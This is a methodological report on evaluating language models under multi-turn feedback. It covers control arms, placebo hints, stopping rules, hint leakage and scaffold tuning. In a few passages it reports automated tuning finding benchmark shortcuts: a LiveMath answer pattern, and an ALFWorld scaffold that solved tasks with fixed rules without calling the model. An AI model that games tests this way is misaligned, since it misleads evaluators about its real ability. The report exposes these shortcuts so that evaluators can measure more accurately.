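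Tuning on the test task is legitimate if the claim is about a system that rewrites its own scaffold while it works. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 revise its memory, skills and tools as it played, and its score rose from 43.3 to 77.5. That result measures adaptation to each game and doesn't estimate how well one fixed scaffold would do on the next game.

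### Reading the four scores

An evaluator needs the scores of both the original and the tuned scaffold on both sets to find out what tuning achieved. The following results are invented, with 100 tasks in each set.

| Result | Development, before | Development, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the gain transfers | 40% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| None of it transfers | 40% | 70% | 38% | 37% |
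| All of it transfers | 40% | 70% | 25% | 55% |
| Tuning changes little | 40% | 42% | 38% | 40% |

In the first row, the score to report for the tuned agent is 50%. Tuning gained 30 points on the development set and 12 on the test set, so about 18 points of the development gain were specific to the tasks the evaluator had studied. The 12-point gain is also uncertain. If the tuned scaffold solves 18 test tasks that the original missed and fails 6 that the original solved, the standard error of the gain is √(18 + 6 − 12²/100), or about 4.7 points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 21 points.

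The "before" scores show whether the two sets were equally hard. When all of the gain transfers, the development score is 15 points above the test score both before and after tuning, so the gap exists because the test set was harder. Without the "before" scores, that gap might look like METR's red flag for overfitting. If tuning changes little on either set, the original scaffold may already have been good enough, or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. The four scores cannot distinguish these explanations, but a second team's attempt to improve the result could.

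All this assumes that the evaluator runs the test set only once, after tuning. If they revise the prompt after seeing a score of 50% and then test again, they have started using the test set as a development set.

The four scores can also look good when the tuning and test sets share a flaw. In LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics test that Ding and colleagues used, 21 of the 35 tuning questions offered an option stating that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was right every time. All three tuning programs found this pattern, and choosing that option also worked on the test set. With one tuned scaffold, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 test questions that offered this option but only 22 of the other 71, so its overall score of 60% is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

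To detect such cases, Ding and colleagues add two more runs. One gives the original scaffold as much computation as the tuned scaffold uses, and the other runs the tuned scaffold with any known shortcuts disabled. If *S* is the score, the gain splits into three parts:

*S*<sub>tuned</sub> − *S*<sub>original</sub> = (*S*<sub>tuned</sub> − *S*<sub>disabled</sub>) + (*S*<sub>matched</sub> − *S*<sub>original</sub>) + (*S*<sub>disabled</sub> − *S*<sub>matched</sub>)

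The first bracket is the effect of the shortcuts, the second is the effect of extra computation, and the third is an upper limit on general improvement. In the 21 cases with a statistically significant gain on the tuning tasks, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The shortcut share is a minimum, because Ding and colleagues could disable only the shortcuts they found.

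The ALFWorld results show why the extra runs are worthwhile. For the smallest model, the tuning program wrote a scaffold that solved every tuning task without calling the model. It used 503 lines of fixed rules about where household objects are likely to be and what to do with them. Testing on unseen tasks, normally a good check for transfer, would not have revealed this on its own, because the tuned scaffolds did almost as well on those tasks as on the tuning tasks.

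## Splitting a multi-turn gain into retries and feedback

Holding back test items protects a score from the evaluator's tuning, but it does not show how much of a multi-turn gain comes from feedback and how much from extra tries. A cumulative success rate rises with more tries even when a system guesses at random. *TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, reports that the cumulative success rate on one dataset rose from 39.1% after one feedback loop to 88.0% after six, and treats the steady rise as evidence that the system was not guessing at random. If each loop had an independent 39.1% chance of success, however, the rate after six would be 1 − 0.609<sup>6</sup>, or about 95%. Because items differ in difficulty, retries without feedback would probably achieve less than that, but only an experiment could show how much less.

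Such an experiment runs the same items under several *control arms*, versions of the evaluation that differ in a single feature. The difference between two arms' scores estimates the effect of that feature.

### What each arm removes

| Arm | What the model receives before its next attempt | What the difference from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | No further attempt | (starting point) |
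| Independent resampling | The original item in a fresh context | Extra tries |
| Revision without feedback | Its own answer and a neutral request to revise | Seeing its own earlier work |
| Correctness feedback | Its answer and the verdict | Knowing whether the answer was right |
| Placebo hint | Its answer, the verdict, and text that looks like a hint but has no useful content | More text, in a particular format |
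| Hint | Its answer, the verdict and a real hint | The content of the hint |

The five differences add up to the whole gain from a single attempt to a hinted one. If an evaluation runs only the top and bottom rows, all of that gain appears to come from the hint. Some differences can be negative, and their sizes can depend on the order of the rows, since a hint may help less when the model can't see the answer it refers to.

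Resampling works only if the model's answers vary. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) found that at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable continuation, it returned an identical program on every retry, which would have made the resampling arm useless. The arms should also use about the same amount of compute. Three rounds of self-criticism and rewriting take seven model calls, so *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares them with seven independent attempts. It selects the most common of the seven answers, which also avoids the need for an answer key to choose one.

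Verma's experiment shows how much the choice of control matters. Three versions of a small programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder, attempted 378 Python tasks and had up to eight retries on each task they failed. In one arm, the model started again from the original task. In another, it saw its failed program and a notice saying only that the program was wrong. Verma calls this a placebo, but in this report's terms it is correctness feedback. Another arm added the test output, showing the failing input, the expected value and the value the program produced.

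| Model size (parameters) | Single attempt | Resampling | Failed program and "wrong" | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

For the smallest model, test output appears to add 12.2 points compared with a single attempt, but the score is 6.1 points lower than with resampling. Extra tries added 18.3 points, seeing the failed program along with the verdict lowered the score by 6.1, and the test output itself added nothing. Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% under resampling.

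*A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best strategy with access to earlier attempts succeeds at least as often as the best strategy without it, because it can ignore them. Verma's models evidently could not, and did worse when shown their earlier attempts. The drop was largest where first attempts were worst, at 13.8 points for a model that solved 20% of the tasks at first and 1.9 points for one that solved 71%. Much stronger models can benefit from seeing earlier attempts, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the programming experiments of Yen and colleagues. An evaluator therefore can't infer from a study of a different model how large the effect will be, or even whether it will help or hurt.

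### Gain and normalised gain

Let acc@*k* be the share of items that a model has solved by its *k*th attempt. The gain over *K* attempts is acc@*K* − acc@1. A model that starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, so researchers also report the normalised gain:

(acc@*K* − acc@1) / (1 − acc@1)

Normalised gain is the share of initially unsolved items that the model later solves. A rise from 20% to 60% and a rise from 80% to 90% both have a normalised gain of 50%, though the first is four times as large in percentage points. The measure becomes unstable when the initial score is near 100%. If a model first solves 98 of 100 items, solving one more gives it a normalised gain of 50%. If the two unsolved items have faulty answer keys, feedback won't help.

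Neither measure separates feedback from retries. The *feedback-specific gain* does, by subtracting the gain that the same number of attempts yields without feedback.

### Thirteen models as students and teachers

The largest experiment of this kind is *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, by Cupiał and colleagues. Thirteen open-weight models, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters, each played both student and teacher. The student attempted a problem, and an automatic checker graded the answer. If it was wrong, the teacher read the attempt and wrote feedback, with instructions not to reveal the answer, and the student tried again, up to ten attempts in all. In the main experiment the teachers did not have the correct answers, though on programming problems they could see how the student's program did on the tests.

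The researchers compared three conditions. In unguided revision, the student was asked only to revise and correct its solution. In self-feedback, the same model acted as both student and teacher. The best-teacher condition used the teacher that gave each student its highest final score. The table shows the average gain over ten attempts, in percentage points. The last column is the best-teacher gain minus the unguided-revision gain.

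| Task set | Unguided revision | Self-feedback | Best teacher | Feedback-specific gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 | 16.2 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 | 17.3 |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 | 10.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual patterns) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 | 11.5 |

On Omni-MATH, students achieved 56% of their best-teacher gain without any teacher. Self-feedback added only 4.0 points over unguided revision, and six of the thirteen students did worse with it. GPT-OSS-120B gained 14.3 points from unguided revision, 6.6 from its own feedback and 15.0 from its best teacher, so even the best teacher's feedback added less than a point. Llama-8B gained 15.2, 10.0 and 40.8 points respectively, so most of its improvement depended on a good teacher.

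The best-teacher figures are probably a little high. Cupiał and colleagues picked each student's best teacher and reported its score on the same problems, so luck influenced the choice. If all thirteen teachers were equally good, the highest of their scores on 512 problems could be as much as three or four points too high by chance. Retesting the chosen pairs on new problems would remove this bias.

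Evaluators should compare the arms' first-attempt scores, before any feedback arrives. On ARC-AGI-1, Gemma4-31B solved 10.5% of the puzzles on its first attempt in the unguided arm and 53.3% in the self-feedback arm. Feedback can't have caused this gap, because the student had not yet received any. Something else must have differed between the runs, so the ARC-AGI-1 comparison is less reliable than the one on Omni-MATH, where average first-attempt scores were within a point of each other.

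Multi-turn testing also changed which model looked better. The next table shows the share of problems that two of the models had solved by the first and tenth attempts.

| Task set and model | First attempt | Tenth, unguided revision | Tenth, best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B | 68.1% | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| Codeforces, Gemma4-31B | 57.1% | 84.2% | 93.0% |
| Omni-MATH, GPT-OSS-120B | 53.5% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
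| Omni-MATH, Gemma4-31B | 42.4% | 66.0% | 72.9% |

On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B led Gemma4-31B by 11 points at the first attempt and trailed it by almost 7 at the tenth. The order also reversed when the models revised their answers without a teacher. Gemma4-31B then recovered 63% of the problems it had first failed, compared with 29% for GPT-OSS-120B, so the reversal does not by itself show that Gemma4-31B is better at using feedback. On Omni-MATH, the order changed only with a teacher, and a lead of 3.2 points on 512 problems could be due to chance.

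Across all pairings, differences between students explained more than three quarters of the variation in gain, and differences between teachers explained at most about 13%. This only slightly weakens the objection that a score obtained with feedback mainly measures the teacher. The students ranged from tiny models to fairly strong ones, so the differences between them were large by design, and the gap between the best and worst teacher for a given student still averaged 16 points on Omni-MATH.

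The study had no independent resampling arm, so the 20.7-point gain from unguided revision combines the benefit of extra tries with whatever the student gained or lost by seeing its previous answer. The gain also reflects some correctness feedback because of the stopping rule, described below.

### A reply that reveals nothing

McFadyen and colleagues isolated the effect of telling a model whether its answer is correct. They tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model made five runs at every task in each of two arms, and could submit up to 999 answers per run within a large budget of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). In the neutral arm, the reply was "Your answer has been saved", whether the answer was right or wrong, and the run continued. In the correctness-feedback arm, the reply stated whether the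 answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. Both arms used the same follow-up request, which invited the model to refine its answer or try something substantially different.

The gains below run from the first submission to the highest cumulative success rate, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | "Saved" message | Correctness feedback | Difference |
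|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 9.3 | 25.2 | 15.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 12.7 | 16.0 | 3.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 8.4 | 12.4 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3.0 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 5.3 | 7.5 | 2.2 |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The table shows a larger difference on TerminalBench than on SWE-Bench Pro, but it reports each arm's gain over its own first submissions, which vary by chance, while the significance test compared eventual success task by task. FrontierMath had only twelve tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real effect there.

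Scores on Humanity's Last Exam probably responded most because the models had no tools for it and so had little way of discovering an error. On SWE-Bench Pro, a model can find errors by running code. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the exam's multiple-choice questions because a model with unlimited submissions could keep guessing until it chose the right option. On the remaining questions, the models needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of the gain.

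The experiment gave both arms the same token budget but not the same number of attempts. To save money, the software ended a run when a model submitted three equivalent answers in a row. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of the neutral runs ended that way. A model that has settled on an answer will repeat it when told only that the answer has been saved, but being told that the answer is wrong gives it a reason to try another. Part of the 15.9 points may therefore come from persistence. That part should count when measuring the verdict's value in practice. To find out whether the verdict improves each new answer, an evaluator should compare the arms at equal numbers of distinct attempts.

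McFadyen and colleagues also divided a fixed token budget among ten independent runs instead of giving it all to one. This raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but added only 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath. The runs came from both feedback conditions and allowed resubmission, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of resampling. It still shows that fresh starts are a serious alternative to feedback on some benchmarks but help very little on others.

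### Placebo feedback

A neutral message is a suitable control for a verdict, but a hint needs a closer match because it also makes the prompt longer, adds structure, and may change how the model works whatever it contains. As in a drug trial, the control should be a placebo. It should match the real feedback in length, layout and tone, and lack only the information about the task.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) built such a placebo for small programming models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested it on 290 pairings of task and model in which eight earlier attempts had all failed the visible tests. Real feedback showed the failed program and a list of facts from running it. The placebo showed the same program with the same number of bullet points, filled with generic advice. The models solved 26 of the 290 with real feedback, 15 more than with the placebo, so the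 facts seem to have helped. But they also solved 26 with resampling, and 18 fewer than that when shown only the failed program. The facts apparently only offset the harm of showing the model its own bad code. İşcan adds that the advantage over the placebo reversed in a small separate sample, and that the two prompts could still differ in exact length and vocabulary.

McNemar's exact test can compare two arms run on the same items, such as resampling and the bare program. Resampling solved 25 pairings that the bare program did not, and the bare program solved 7 that resampling did not. The test uses only these 32 disagreements, because pairings on which the arms agree don't show which arm is better. If the arms were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 7 would occur about 0.2% of the time.

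*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses a subtler placebo. Models in the study read a programming problem and wrote test inputs meant to expose faulty solutions. With real feedback, a model learned after each of the first two rounds which faulty programs each of its inputs had caught. The placebo kept the number of rounds, the size of the history and the number of programs caught, but randomly reassigned which input had caught which program. A model could still see roughly how well it was doing, but not which of its inputs had worked.

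On 114 tasks, the differences in the share of faulty programs caught were as follows, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Real feedback minus resampling | −6.11 | +2.73 |
| Placebo minus resampling | −6.24 | +3.23 |
| Real feedback minus placebo | +0.13 | −0.50 |

The older model did worse and the newer one did better with both real feedback and the scrambled placebo, so the effect came from the multi-round format or the rough sense of progress. Without the placebo, readers would naturally have attributed the effect to the feedback itself. On another 138 tasks, real feedback beat the placebo by 1.99 points for the older model (95% interval 0.08 to 3.88) and by 0.28 for the newer one (−1.41 to 2.03). The researchers had set two points in advance as the smallest difference that mattered, and neither result was precise enough to establish or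 rule out an effect of that size. When they compared equal numbers of usable test inputs, the differences became −0.30 for the older model and 0.78 for the newer one.

The design is good, but it produced weaker evidence than it could have. Liang and colleagues devised the placebo after seeing the first results with real feedback. For the later tasks, they lowered the required number of faulty programs from 20 to 18 because too few tasks had qualified, but did so before running any model. They describe the value of the detailed feedback as unresolved, which seems right. Because the placebo retained the overall counts, the experiment also can't show whether those counts helped.

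A study with many arms is more likely to find a difference by chance. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) therefore treats any effect found while exploring the data as a hypothesis, and accepts it only after measuring it again on newly generated answers.

### When the stopping rule gives the verdict

Most multi-turn evaluations end an episode at the first correct answer, so the model can infer from a second request, however neutrally worded, that its first answer was wrong. Huang and colleagues found this flaw in early claims of self-correction.

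Suppose a model has two candidate answers to every question. Its first choice is right 60% of the time, its second choice is right the other 40%, and it switches whenever the evaluator asks it to reconsider. If the evaluator asks only after wrong answers, the model scores 100% by the second turn. If the evaluator asks every time and grades the final answer, the model scores 40%. The model cannot detect or correct its own errors in either case, so the gain from 60% to 100% comes entirely from the evaluator's rule of stopping once an answer is right.

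Some studies have a milder form of this flaw. Cupiał and colleagues asked the model in their unguided arm for a "corrected solution" only after a wrong answer, which revealed that the answer was wrong. The guided arm revealed this too, so their feedback-specific gain of 16.2 points on Omni-MATH measures only what a teacher's explanation added beyond that. Liu and colleagues openly send "try again" after each wrong answer and nothing after a right one, because they want to train models to respond to that signal. Signaling errors this way is a problem only when someone reports the result as revision without feedback.

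A related problem arises when the evaluator reruns only poor results. *DrawingBench* gives the model advice and a second turn if its first drawing scores below 0.9, and skips this turn in 71.2% of cases. Low-scoring items tend to score higher on a second try even if the model ignores the advice. Rerunning the same items without advice would measure that increase.

To remove the hidden verdict, the evaluator can send the same message after every answer and continue for a fixed number of turns. McFadyen and colleagues sent the same message in their neutral arm but did not fix the number of turns. Fixing the number takes more compute, because the model keeps working on items it has already solved. The evaluator can use less by continuing after only a random share of correct answers and telling the model that a further request does not mean it was wrong. The evaluator can then also count how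 often the model abandons a right answer, which is impossible under the usual rule of stopping at a correct answer.

### First, last and best submissions

An evaluator that hides its verdicts from the model can still use them to choose which submission counts. The two-answer model above scores 60% if the evaluator grades its first submission, 40% if it grades the last, and 100% if any correct submission counts, because the evaluator then picks the correct answer for the model.

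When McFadyen and colleagues rescored their neutral arm by first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, models that found a correct answer kept it. The headline gain is 12.7 points on both benchmarks, but a user who takes the final answer would get much more of that gain on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, a language model asked to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. A score obtained that way fairly describes a system that includes such a selector.

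A model's last answer can be much worse than its best. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, asked models to improve their work over twelve turns, even if it was already good. On 50 hard mathematics problems, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was right 6.9% of the time at the first turn and 40.5% at the twelfth, but it answered 46 of the 50 correctly at some point. The study used five different prompts, so part of the difference may come from pooling conversations as well as turns. In programming, the stronger models peaked on the first turn, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 90% under one prompt, and often fell almost to zero by the fourth. Scoring by best submission would have hidden this decline. The decline would probably be smaller in an ordinary conversation, because these models saw only their previous output and not the original task.

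Longer projects show the same pattern. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), agents designed training data for other models and received a score for each version. A later version beat the first in 14 of 24 settings. Of the 23 runs that continued after reaching their best score, 18 ended with a lower score and five returned to it. Keeping the best version makes sense if the scores that identify it will also be available in real use.

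Giving credit when any submission is correct also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, and its errors are independent, a model that submits ten wrong answers has a 9.6% chance of earning credit. McFadyen and colleagues checked the language model that graded Humanity's Last Exam and found one false acceptance in 2,186 wrong submissions, a rate too low to matter over ten tries. Their HealthBench grader was much noisier, with errors that had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1 and were about as often too high as too low. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out over many submissions, which is true of an average but not of a score that keeps only the highest grade. If a model submitted three equally good answers and the errors were independent, the highest grade would be about 0.2 too high on average. Errors on similar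 answers are probably correlated, which would reduce the effect, but some of the HealthBench gain may be noise.

Liang and colleagues measured a similar inflation by comparing a single call to the model with a method that also mutated the resulting test inputs and kept the most successful ones. When one accepted program decided what counted as a correct output, the method appeared to gain about 12 points on the 114 tasks. Much of that gain came from inputs that the problem statement did not allow. After the researchers removed tests on which other accepted programs disagreed, the gain fell to about 2 points, and resampling with the same number of candidates did 6 to 11 points better.

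### Keeping the arms comparable

The cleanest comparisons start every arm from the same first attempt, as Verma's did, so any difference in scores comes from what happened afterwards. The evaluator should report first, last and best submissions for each arm, with the number of attempts and tokens used. If the correctness-feedback arm stops at the first success, its last submission on each solved item is also its best, whereas a neutral arm can replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Comparing the two by last submission therefore includes the benefit of knowing when to stop. A programmer with a reliable set of tests has that benefit in practice, but a patient asking about symptoms does not.

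Long conversations are rarely necessary. In the experiments of Cupiał and colleagues, the second attempt accounted for 31% to 58% of the ten-attempt gain, and the first five attempts accounted for 71% to 87%. Stopping at five would halve the maximum number of attempts, and the saved attempts could be used to run another arm. Tasks that need a long search, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are exceptions because stopping early would miss much of the effect.

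An evaluator who can run only one control should choose it to match the claim. Resampling tests whether a feedback loop is worth using, and a placebo tests whether the model uses what the feedback contains. For an agent that receives results over many rounds, a useful control is a model that makes a single recommendation at the start. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared such a control with a language model that steered simulated laboratory choices using new results at each stage. It detected no advantage for the repeated feedback, but it cautions that this does not prove the two equivalent.

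## Keeping hints from giving away the answer

A placebo can show that a hint's content mattered, but not whether the hint taught the model something or just gave away the answer. Giving away the answer is a particular risk when the tutor, interviewer or simulated user who writes the hints knows the solution.

### How hints narrow the choice

Suppose a model is asked which planet William Herschel discovered in 1781, and it knows nothing about Herschel. A guess among the eight planets has a 12.5% chance of being right. The hint "it is one of the four giant planets" raises the chance to 25%, "it is smaller than Saturn" raises it to 50%, and "it is the nearer of the remaining two to the Sun" makes the answer certain. No hint names Uranus, but together they supply log₂(8) = 3 bits, enough to pick one planet out of eight. The model must know the sizes and order of the planets to use these hints,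 so a correct answer is evidence of that knowledge, but no longer evidence that the model knows the history of astronomy.

*HintEval* (Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for assessing hints, scores this narrowing separately from leakage. *Convergence* measures how far a hint narrows the possible answers, and *answer leakage* measures how far it reveals the answer, both from 0 to 1. For a question about Michael Jackson, the hint that he is called the "King of Pop" scores 1 for convergence but 0.37 for leakage. A hint about his 39 Guinness World Records narrows the answers less (0.64) but leaks more (0.53). An evaluator who screened these two hints by leakage alone would discard the one about the records and keep the one that narrows the answers more. The two scores are positively correlated across large sets of hints, so screening by leakage has some value, but it can miss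 hints that leave only one possible answer.

Running the same items with and without hints measures how much the hints contribute. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with puzzles from an online forum, where people write the hints for their own puzzles. On the puzzles with hints, removing them lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 55.3% to 44.7% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50.0% to 35.0%. Nearly all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where the scores fell by 23.5 and 26.3 points respectively. On puzzles that never had hints, the two runs used identical prompts and the scores differed by at most 1.4 points, which shows how much they vary by chance. Only about 40 of the 255 puzzles had hints, so GPT-6.1 Sol's drop represents a net loss of four puzzles, and the hints added only about two points to either model's overall score.

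### The DevAI interviewer

A helper that responds to each draft can reveal much more than a fixed hint. *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks* (Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of help on DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks that mostly involve machine learning. Each task has a list of requirements, some of which depend on others. One model, the interviewee, writes a program. A second model, the interviewer, reads the program, any error messages and a reference solution, and writes hints. The interviewee revises its program until the interviewer accepts it or the rounds run out. The score is the share of requirements that the final program meets, counting a requirement only if the program also meets those it depends on.

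The percentage scores that Rontogiannis and colleagues report with GPT-4.1-mini as the interviewer give little support to their conclusion that single-turn tests "severely underestimate" what models can do.

| Interviewee | Without hints | With hints | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.45 | 6.64 | −28.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.83 | 53.96 | +7.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.02 | 45.55 | −9.47 |
| o3-mini | 55.76 | 56.68 | +0.92 |
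| o4-mini | 50.55 | 58.89 | +8.34 |

The average fell from 48.7% to 44.3%. Without GPT-3.5, which struggled to write out a complete program again after each hint, the average rose by 1.7 points. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the interviewer, most models gained very little.

Even the gains of seven or eight points are hard to credit to the interviewees. Under its instructions, the interviewer must start with minimal hints, give more explicit ones if an error persists, and finally provide code from the reference solution. It must also provide the reference code that downloads the dataset. The only category in which every model improved was requirements about datasets and the computing environment. One hint gave o3-mini the exact name and configuration of the dataset to load, another gave o4-mini the name of the column that held the labels, and a third gave GPT-3.5 an entire start-up script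 to copy.

It is reasonable to give the model this help, since knowing where to find a dataset is not much of a programming skill and a developer could look it up. If a model fails only because it lacks the address, that is close to what METR calls a spurious failure. But the download code belongs in the original task, for both the guided and unguided conditions, so that any remaining gain has to come from something else.

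The study also lacks two controls: the same number of revisions without hints, and hints from an interviewer without the reference solution. Experts gave 100 of GPT-4.1-mini's hints an average rating of 4.32 out of 5, but the rating combined how useful a hint was with how little it revealed. It also allowed revealing hints if the model would otherwise have remained stuck, so a highly rated hint may still have given away the solution. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes repair a failed program with hints from an interviewer who has the solution, and that the same kind of help can make another model's program worse, but not how much ability the single-turn test missed.

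### What a leak check can catch

Some researchers check the helper's messages for leaked answers. In the Google DeepMind paper *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model privileged information, such as the correct solution or the results of hidden tests, and had it guide a student model without revealing the answer. They tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models on hard mathematics, visual patterns, programming and general reasoning, and plotted the share of problems solved by each turn. Larger Gemini models generally did better than smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the mathematics problems, the two started almost level, then GPT-5 pulled ahead. All four models left many problems unsolved after several rounds of help.

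Klissarov and colleagues checked the teacher's messages for leaked answers in two ways. A program searched each message for the answer, and a judge model compared the message with the question and the correct solution. Together they flagged an average of 0.3% of cases. If that is a rate per message, a conversation with ten messages has about a 3% chance of containing a flagged leak, so stated answers probably explain little of the improvement.

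The detectors look for a revealed solution, but a series of hints can narrow the possibilities without revealing one. In one published conversation, the student had to find how the solution of an equation behaves at large distances. The teacher first told it not to assume that the solution tends to zero, and later ruled out another assumed form. The student then wrote that the hint had asked it to reconsider whether the solution tends to 1, which became the leading term of its answer, 1 + 1/√(*x* − *t*). A search for the full expression would not flag such a hint, and a judge that looked only for a complete solution might not either.

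*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* provides the best evidence that this gap matters. Giving teachers the answers to linguistic puzzles raised students' success within ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%, although a separate audit found leaks in no more than 5% of teachers' messages.

Another check compares a model's score when it gets hints with its score when it gets the full answer. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025) did this for programming feedback written by GPT-4o, which could see the correct code. One model solved 70.0% of the problems with this feedback and 97.9% with the correct code itself. For another model, the figures were 68.5% and 79.7%. These gaps rule out wholesale copying, but feedback that gave away half of each solution could also produce them.

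Research on tutoring suggests evaluators should be suspicious of very effective helpers. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the tutor models that most improved students' success also leaked many solutions, often by solving the problem themselves. LearnLM 2.0, a model specialised for teaching, leaked very little but produced smaller gains.

Hints can give away the answer even when the score barely rises, because models sometimes ignore good advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the same wrong answer after precise corrections in some of the conversations that Klissarov and colleagues published. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found similar resistance even when the helper had nearly complete correct answers. The evaluator therefore needs to examine the hints as well as the score.

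### Simulated users who know too much

A simulated user who has the reference answer can give it away, just as a tutor can. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) shortened programming questions to one-sentence summaries, so that models had to get the missing details from a simulated user. That user had the full question and a correct program, and was told not to reveal the exact solution.

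On APPS, a set of programming problems, ten models averaged 33.5% when given the full question and one attempt. They averaged 42.8% when given only the summary but up to five rounds of suggested code changes. The missing details alone cannot explain why they did better than with the full question. Extra tries and stopping at the first correct program probably helped, and Pan and colleagues suggest that the user may also have offered general guidance on solving problems. In their control, models criticised their own work for five rounds and scored 3.4%, but those models never received the missing details. A simulated user who has the full question but not the program would be a more informative control.

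Pan and colleagues do not claim that their simulated user realistically represents human programmers. The choice of simulator can also change the result. In *FIGS* (2026), a test of how assistants handle emotional conversations, using a stronger model to simulate the user raised one of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's failure rates from 17% to 42%. Rates of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not depend on the simulator. Evaluators should therefore use the same simulator for every model they compare and name it in their report.

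### Fixing the hints in advance

The evaluator can limit what a helper reveals by writing a series of increasingly explicit hints before testing begins. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three levels, which would also suit an evaluation. The first points to the key concept, the second describes the method or intermediate steps, and the third gives substantial guidance but leaves the model to finish the solution. The evaluator starts with no help, tells the model only that its answer was wrong after the first failure, and moves up one level after each further failure. The evaluator should record the level at which the model succeeded on each item. The DevAI interviewer also became more explicit after repeated errors, but the published scores combine successes that followed a gentle reminder with those that followed a piece of the solution.

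A simulated user can follow a similar rule. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) sets conditions for when the user may reveal each kind of information, and a checker can replay the conversation to verify every disclosure. In that study, the rule changed how the systems ranked but had no detectable effect on their individual scores.

The evaluator should then give the same hints to a much weaker model. If the weaker model also solves the item with the hints but not without them, the hints probably contained most of the solution. Failure is less informative, because the weaker model may not understand a hint that gives a lot away. If the hints respond to the stronger model's draft, the evaluator should also test the weaker model with the draft but no hints, since the draft itself may help.

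Hiding the answer from the hint-giver prevents it from copying the answer or steering the model towards it, but some of its hints will be wrong. Hiding the answer also doesn't help much if the hint-giver can solve the item itself. Mozafari and colleagues found that hints written without access to the answer generally leaked more than hints written with it, so hints still need to be checked for leaks when the answer is hidden. Running the evaluation both with and without giving the hint-giver the answer shows how much of the gain depends on that access.

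The evaluator can also test the hint-giver before using it. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) describes a simulated student that tries to extract the solution from a tutor while judge models label each turn for leaks. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) instead tests the student, varying the feedback to see whether the student switches to the right answer regardless of what the feedback contains. If hints about a mistake the model didn't make work as well as hints about the one it did, the model is not using the hints' specific content.

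### Testing a parallel item

A ladder shows how much help the model needed, but not whether it learned a method. Educational psychologists have long faced this problem with children. In *dynamic assessment*, the examiner teaches during the test and observes how the child responds. In the 1980s, Ann Brown and Joseph Campione gave children a fixed series of increasingly explicit prompts and counted how many each child needed. They then set new problems to see how far the learning transferred. Such a test also needs a control, because research on *practice effects* shows that people tend to score higher when they retake an ability test, even without teaching, and that the gain is larger when the questions are identical.

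The evaluator can write items in pairs that require the same method but have different details and answers. Choosing at random which item gets hints prevents a consistent difference in difficulty from biasing the result. After coaching the model on one item, the evaluator tests it on the other without hints, first in the same context and then in a fresh one. A model without stored memory starts a fresh context with its original ability, so the second test measures what it could do before coaching. If the fresh-context score rises after coaching, information has probably passed between conversations.

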